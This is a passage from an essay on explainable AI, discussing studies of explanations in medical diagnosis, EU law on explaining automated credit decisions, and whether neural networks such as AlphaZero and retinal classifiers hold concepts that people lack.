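A third study randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. One kind was a counterfactual, an altered version of the image that the classifier would label differently. The other two marked the parts of the original image that had influenced the label. People who saw counterfactuals scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. This fits Miller's review, because a counterfactual shows why the classifier gave one label rather than the other. However, the participants were not medical experts, and more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

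Tirtha Chanda and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas, and compared an ordinary AI system with one that explained its diagnosis through features that dermatologists already look for. The explanations raised balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on melanomas and on harmless moles, by 2.8 percentage points. In the group's 2024 study of 116 clinicians, similar explanations increased confidence and trust but didn't improve accuracy more than AI advice alone. The benefit therefore seems real but small, and not entirely consistent.

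*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested 121 people who had to diagnose strep throat remotely. With AI advice and supporting information, they identified about 60% of the infected patients, compared with 10% when they used a standard clinical rule. For the supporting information, one group was told how well the model performs in general, another saw how much each symptom had contributed, and a third saw examples. All three groups identified between 60% and 62% of the infected patients, so explaining the individual diagnosis apparently helped no more than describing the model's general performance.

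Asking doctors whether an explanation was useful is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure under four conditions: no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI suggestion, and an AI suggestion plus a list of the inputs that mattered most. The AI suggestions changed what the doctors prescribed, but adding the list made no further difference. Doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness did not predict whether it had influenced them.

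Patients can be satisfied for poor reasons too. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, 113 students each played a patient whose diagnosis came from a program called MediBot. Its first diagnosis was an intestinal parasite, its second was irritable bowel syndrome, and its final one was coeliac disease. Explanations that included pictures or examples raised the students' satisfaction and trust, although the first two diagnoses were wrong.

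These results may disagree because some explanations make the advice easier to check than others. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced blind agreement when they made checking a route much easier than solving the maze. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border. A patch of colour on an X-ray is harder to check, because it shows a clinician where to look but not what to look for. Nobody has shown that this is why the studies disagree, because they also differ in the participants' expertise, how often the model was wrong, and how realistic the task was. The radiographers and students in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, for example, were less accurate than expected, but they viewed the images one at a time on their own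 devices.

There is much less evidence about people in Lucie's position. Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues (2022) showed people an automated loan decision and varied how much of it was explained. This affected how fairly people thought the system had informed the applicant, and those who thought it fairer in this respect also found the system more trustworthy. But these people were judging an imaginary case, and their good opinion would benefit a bank just as much if its model were bad. It would be more useful to know whether applicants who get an explanation find more errors in their files, or are more likely to get a loan next time.

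### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can still make such decisions when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. It must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The person is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

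Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected the argument that the agency only supplies a number and the lender makes the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what a credit agency has to tell the people it assesses. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract that cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit, which could hardly explain the refusal. An expert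 appointed by the court in Vienna thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert thought she should also receive a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency must explain these concisely and in a form she can understand, so sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The agency cannot refuse on the grounds that its system is complicated. If it claims that the explanation contains trade secrets, it must show them to the authority or court, which decides how much CK may see. Austrian law could not impose a general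 rule denying her the information.

The Court asks for the principles actually applied, so the explanation must be faithful. The Court also wants it to be short, but shorter explanations are usually less accurate. One way round this, suggested in the judgment, is to state how far different data would have led to a different result. "With no late payments, you would have been accepted" is short, and anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the input and running the model again. It also explains why the bank refused Lucie rather than accepting her. The two imaginary banks with identical Shapley values would have to give her different answers about clearing her late payments.

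The bank could still mention only a change that makes it look good. If she had two faults that were each enough for a refusal, the bank could even tell her truthfully that correcting one wouldn't have helped. The Court only says that a national court could accept this kind of answer, so a judge could still ask for more.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a person takes the final decision. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out that people seriously affected by a decision can ask whoever used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. They must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right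 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right, set out in Article 86, yet. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave its starting date as 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendments postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and the duties of the companies behind them, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, doesn't change the date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The right has therefore formally applied since August, but it depends on a classification that doesn't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. It might not have to explain an older system even after that,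 because the Act covers private companies' older systems only if their design changes significantly after the classification rules start to apply.

If Lucie's bank were in the EU, the two laws would answer her questions roughly as follows:

| What Lucie wants to know | GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Article 86, once it can be used |
|---|---|---|
| What does the 550 mean? | Yes, including its consequences for her | Partly, through the score's role in the refusal |
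| What makes it an assessment of her creditworthiness? | Probably not | Probably not |
| Which considerations led to it? | Which of her data the bank used, and how | The main elements of the decision |
| What should she change? | Perhaps, if the bank says what different data would have done | Not expressly |

Neither law clearly requires the bank to say that SmartCredit learned from assessors' scores rather than from repayments, though a judge might count this among the principles applied. That fact matters most to her question about what makes the 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. An explanation of her own case also might not reveal unfair treatment. Arcuschin and colleagues detected religion's influence on loan decisions by comparing many files.

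### The comparison with medicines

London's argument about aspirin suggests that such laws require the wrong thing, and that a good record in trials should be enough. The studies of clinicians give this some support. Telling people the model's record helped them diagnose strep throat as much as explanations did, and the explanations in Jabbour's study didn't protect clinicians from a model that should have failed a good trial.

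The comparison works less well for loans, because a lender can't easily run the trial. Suppose a bank accepts 800 of 1,000 applicants and 760 of them repay. That 95% repayment rate doesn't show how many of the 200 refused applicants would have repaid, which could be 20 or 180. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people its model rejects. Some lenders might do this on a small scale, but otherwise nobody can test whether the refusals are right the way researchers test a drug.

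Even a thoroughly tested system makes mistakes about individuals. A patient can stop taking a drug that doesn't help, but a rejected applicant has to contest the rejection. The Court of Justice reasoned that the right to contest a decision doesn't fully protect people who can't understand the reasons for it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes the same point about decisions on credit, insurance, jobs and housing. If Lucie's file contained somebody else's debts, she would need to know that they had counted against her, however accurate the model was on average.

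A human review, which a defender of unexplained systems could offer Lucie instead of an explanation, is a better safeguard if she and the reviewer both know what the decision depended on. Otherwise, Lucie would have to prepare without knowing whether to bring her payslips or proof that she had paid her bills. The reviewer might also defer to the score, as many clinicians seem to have deferred to the biased model.

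Lucie wouldn't need to understand the whole network to have grounds for a complaint. She would have them if the bank had to admit that it would have accepted her at a different address, even if nobody could tell her what the 13,483 in the middle of the network stood for.

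## Machine concepts that have no human name

The 13,483 in the middle of SmartCredit might stand for a real pattern in how people handle money, one that nobody at the bank has noticed. In that case the bank couldn't explain the number because its staff lacked the concept, even though the network might be working properly.

### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for tiny movements that people made unintentionally when he reached the right number. Researchers now call it a Clever Hans problem when a network relies on a shortcut, such as the hospital's marker on an X-ray.

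Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the opposite case. A network trained on a vast and poorly understood collection of data succeeds by using a feature that also works on new data but that no person has a concept of. Scientists would then have accurate predictions that they didn't understand. The two cases are similar in that Hans had also detected something real that people hadn't noticed, although it had nothing to do with arithmetic.

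Boge thinks such a network has a functional concept proxy rather than a concept. The proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others. One of his examples is a network that generates pictures. When researchers switched off the units that corresponded to trees, trees disappeared from the pictures. Other units produced greyish-violet smudges, and switching those off improved the pictures. Boge argues that someone with the concept of a bed would never learn to connect beds with smudges, so the network had probably learned only which pixels tend to occur together.

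I don't find this decisive, because people make strange connections too. Burge's patient thought arthritis could spread to his thigh, and we still say he has the concept of arthritis. But even if the argument fails, the idea of a proxy is useful because it lets us say that part of a network stands in for a concept in one task, while leaving open whether it could do anything else.

A machine's concept is easier to recognise when people already have it, as a network called SciNet shows. Researchers trained it to predict a pendulum's future position from its past positions, and made it pass the data through three units. The activity of one unit matched the strength of the force pulling the pendulum back, another matched how quickly the swing dies away, and the third was barely active. Nobody had given SciNet these quantities, but the researchers could recognise them only because they knew which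 quantities to plot the units against. With data that nobody understood, they would not have known what to compare the units with.

### Telling men's eyes from women's

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to check for disease. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported a network that predicted a patient's sex from such a photograph with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

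Like Clever Hans, the network might have relied on an irrelevant cue, such as the type of camera if a clinic with mostly male patients used a different one. A later study, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021), used 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives the accuracy of that study's network as 86.5% on Biobank photographs and 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. The drop suggests that the network relied partly on something specific to Biobank, though the patients or the picture quality may also have differed. Since 78.6% is still far better than guessing, the network had probably also learned something about eyes.

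It has been harder to find out which features the networks use. In Korot's network, the most important region was the fovea, the small pit that gives us sharp central vision. In a similar network by Munk and colleagues, it was the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The two networks may use different cues, or the methods for finding important regions may have given a misleading result. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* reports that the features remain hard to identify, even with heat maps and measurements.

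Parsa Delavari and colleagues made more progress in 2023 by treating heat maps only as a source of ideas. They drew 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas from the maps. Nine of these showed up in a new set of photographs, and five of the nine in another. Men's retinas had longer and more branched blood vessels, for example, and a darker area around the optic disc. The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than guessing before the training and did clearly better afterwards. The doctors needed only concepts they already had, such as length, branching and darkness, which nobody had connected with sex.

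Those five differences may be only a small part of what the networks use. A network could reach an AUC of 0.97 without any cue that a person could notice. Suppose that retinas vary in 4,500 independent details, each present in 51% of men and 49% of women. A single detail would give an AUC of only 0.51. But a network that used them all would count about 2,295 in a typical man and 2,205 in a typical woman, with a standard deviation of about 34 in each group, which gives an AUC of about 0.97. An ophthalmologist could understand this explanation and still be unable to tell a man's eye from a woman's by looking. Nobody knows how much of the real networks' success comes from patterns like this.

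### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, while a search tries out continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many of the network's representations correspond closely to human chess concepts, even though AlphaZero never saw a human game.

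In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people don't have. They first ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent directions each resulting set of vectors covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The difference is only a hint that AlphaZero has concepts people lack, since a direction needn't be a concept.

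To find particular concepts, they used the fact that AlphaZero's search considers worse lines of play as well as the one it chooses. They looked for a direction v along which the chosen line scores higher than the rejected one at every step, and took the v with the smallest numbers:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's vectors for the positions that the chosen and rejected lines reach at step t. Suppose each vector has three numbers, and the chosen line passes through (3, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 2) while the rejected line passes through (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3). A v of all zeros would meet the condition as written, so we require a gap of at least 1 between the two scores at each step. The smallest solution is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the chosen line scores of 1.5 and 2 and the rejected line 0.5 at both steps. The candidate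 concept is whatever the first number represents. In practice, the researchers compared each chosen line with several rejected ones, and they picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed.

Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first checked whether another network could learn each concept. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the others. It learned more from training on the concept's positions than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

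They then tested whether each remaining concept was new to people by reconstructing its vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the better reconstruction however many they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. A concept could pass this second filter even if a grandmaster had already thought of it, as long as it had left little trace in the sample of human games.

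Four grandmasters took part, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. Each one tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
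|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. The usual formula gives about 0.32 or more for any set of results that fits these figures. The gain may well be real, but is less certain than the paper suggests.

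What the grandmasters learned is also uncertain. The new puzzles may have been easier, or AlphaZero's solutions may only have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves, though Schut and colleagues reply that players this strong do that anyway. A comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did, could have settled this. The study had only four grandmasters and no such group, so the researchers are right to call it a proof of concept.

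Two of the puzzles show what one of these concepts is like. In the first, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's new position weakened Black's king, so White could give up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. If the pawn had stayed on its original square, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Players have long known about provoking weaknesses and giving up material, but these combinations surprised the grandmaster, who called the pawn advance "not natural".

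Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the training and two afterwards. The grandmaster may have acquired a concept that neither player nor researchers could put into words, or may only have learned to worry less about losing material.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can learn a machine's concepts from puzzles, but most people share concepts by talking. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for what machines represent. Researchers found a neuron that distinguished positive from negative reviews and called it a "sentiment neuron". That name makes it easy to assume that the neuron tracks exactly what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind people that they still have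 to find out what it tracks. The word could also combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat".

Hewitt and colleagues accept that our existing words may be enough to describe anything, but point out that it would be tiresome to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. I think they thereby concede that we could understand AI using our existing vocabulary, only slowly. They also argue that as models grow and become superhuman, their concepts are more likely to move further from ours than to match them. AlphaZero is a mixed case, since it surpassed people and still developed many of their concepts.

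A language model has a vector for each word, and their method adds one for the new word. The researchers put the word into prompts that end with an instruction such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each prompt with an answer of the kind they want and an ordinary answer. Gradient descent then adjusts only the new vector to make the wanted answers more likely. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

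*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes an informal experiment with Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. The researchers trained a new word for the model, using one-sentence answers as examples. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack". Although this looked like a mistake, asking Gemma for "a lack answer", without using the new word, shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu was little more than the names of three ingredients. The instruction also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

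Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people wouldn't use it to mean brief. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, adds that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone. So "lack" reflected something about the training answers that the researchers' description left out. A person might still guess that a "lack answer" leaves a lot out.

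The same paper tested new words for seven simple concepts. The researchers trained each word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions. They also asked the model to describe each word or give synonyms for it, and tested prompts that used the description or synonyms instead of the word. The scores show how far each prompt moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training answers. For answer length, for example, the ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers 1.2, so a model that averaged 2 sentences would score (42.9 − 2) / (42.9 − 1.2), or about 98%.

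| What the word was trained to produce | New word | Model's own description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

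So the model could often describe a word well enough to reproduce its effect, even though its training had contained no descriptions. But a description can have the right effect without being accurate. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as producing truncated sentences, missing words or random characters. A model that followed this description would give wrong answers even if the word had come to mean something else.

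People chose nearly all of these concepts, so the experiments mainly show that a new word can convey a human concept to a machine. The researchers trained one word on answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, which is closer to a machine concept. A person could use this word in a prompt and get the intended kind of answer without knowing what made an answer probable, so they might not have the concept themselves.

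### Can a concept be completely alien?

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content of a language model's states may be "partly or fully alien". On their theory, a state's content depends on what training selected it to track, and training a network is very different from growing up as a person. The model could therefore divide up the world in ways we don't, even though people wrote the text it learned from.

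The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that the idea of a fully alien way of dividing up the world makes no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he asked how we could tell that a creature had concepts if we could translate none of them. We can recognise sounds as a language only by working out what some of them mean. If a stranger says the same word each time it starts to rain, we may take it to mean rain, but only because we assume that the stranger has noticed the rain and is right about it. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that we agree with them about a great deal.

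Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's argument confuses what we can recognise with what can exist. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could never understand general relativity, but it would be absurd for them to conclude that there was nothing to understand. We may be in the same position relative to some other creature. This seems right to me, and it shows that there could be concepts that we could never understand. But the people in the example share most of our everyday concepts, so Davidson could still deny that a creature could have only concepts that we could never understand.

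Davidson's argument also concerns speakers with beliefs, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss internal states. We could have evidence from training history that such a state has content, without translating it. But to say what the content is, we would have to describe it, if only as "the pattern in these 4,500 details". A pattern we can describe like that is translatable, although it may be useless to anyone without a computer.

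People might call a machine's concept alien just because they have no word for it. "Lack" seems to be an example, since anyone who reads a few of the answers can see what they have in common. It is no more mysterious than the Dutch word "gezelligheid", which Hewitt and colleagues mention because English has no single word for warmth and cosiness in company.

Other machine concepts take some training to learn. The ophthalmologists are good evidence that people can learn them, at least when somebody can break the pattern down into things they already know how to see. The grandmasters are weaker evidence that people can also learn a concept from examples when nobody can say what it is. Boge's worry is less serious for concepts like these, because people can learn them too.

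His worry is most serious for patterns too complicated for anyone to hold in mind. We have good reason to expect such patterns, since a network can combine thousands of weak cues and a person can't, but none of these studies has clearly identified one. People have had trouble explaining the retinal networks, which may be because the networks use such patterns or because they use a few simple cues that nobody has thought to measure. The AlphaZero study couldn't have found such patterns easily, because it discarded whatever a student network failed to learn from examples. If SmartCredit's 13,483 stands for a pattern of this kind, the bank could name it, but neither Lucie nor the staff could use the name to spot the pattern in her next application.
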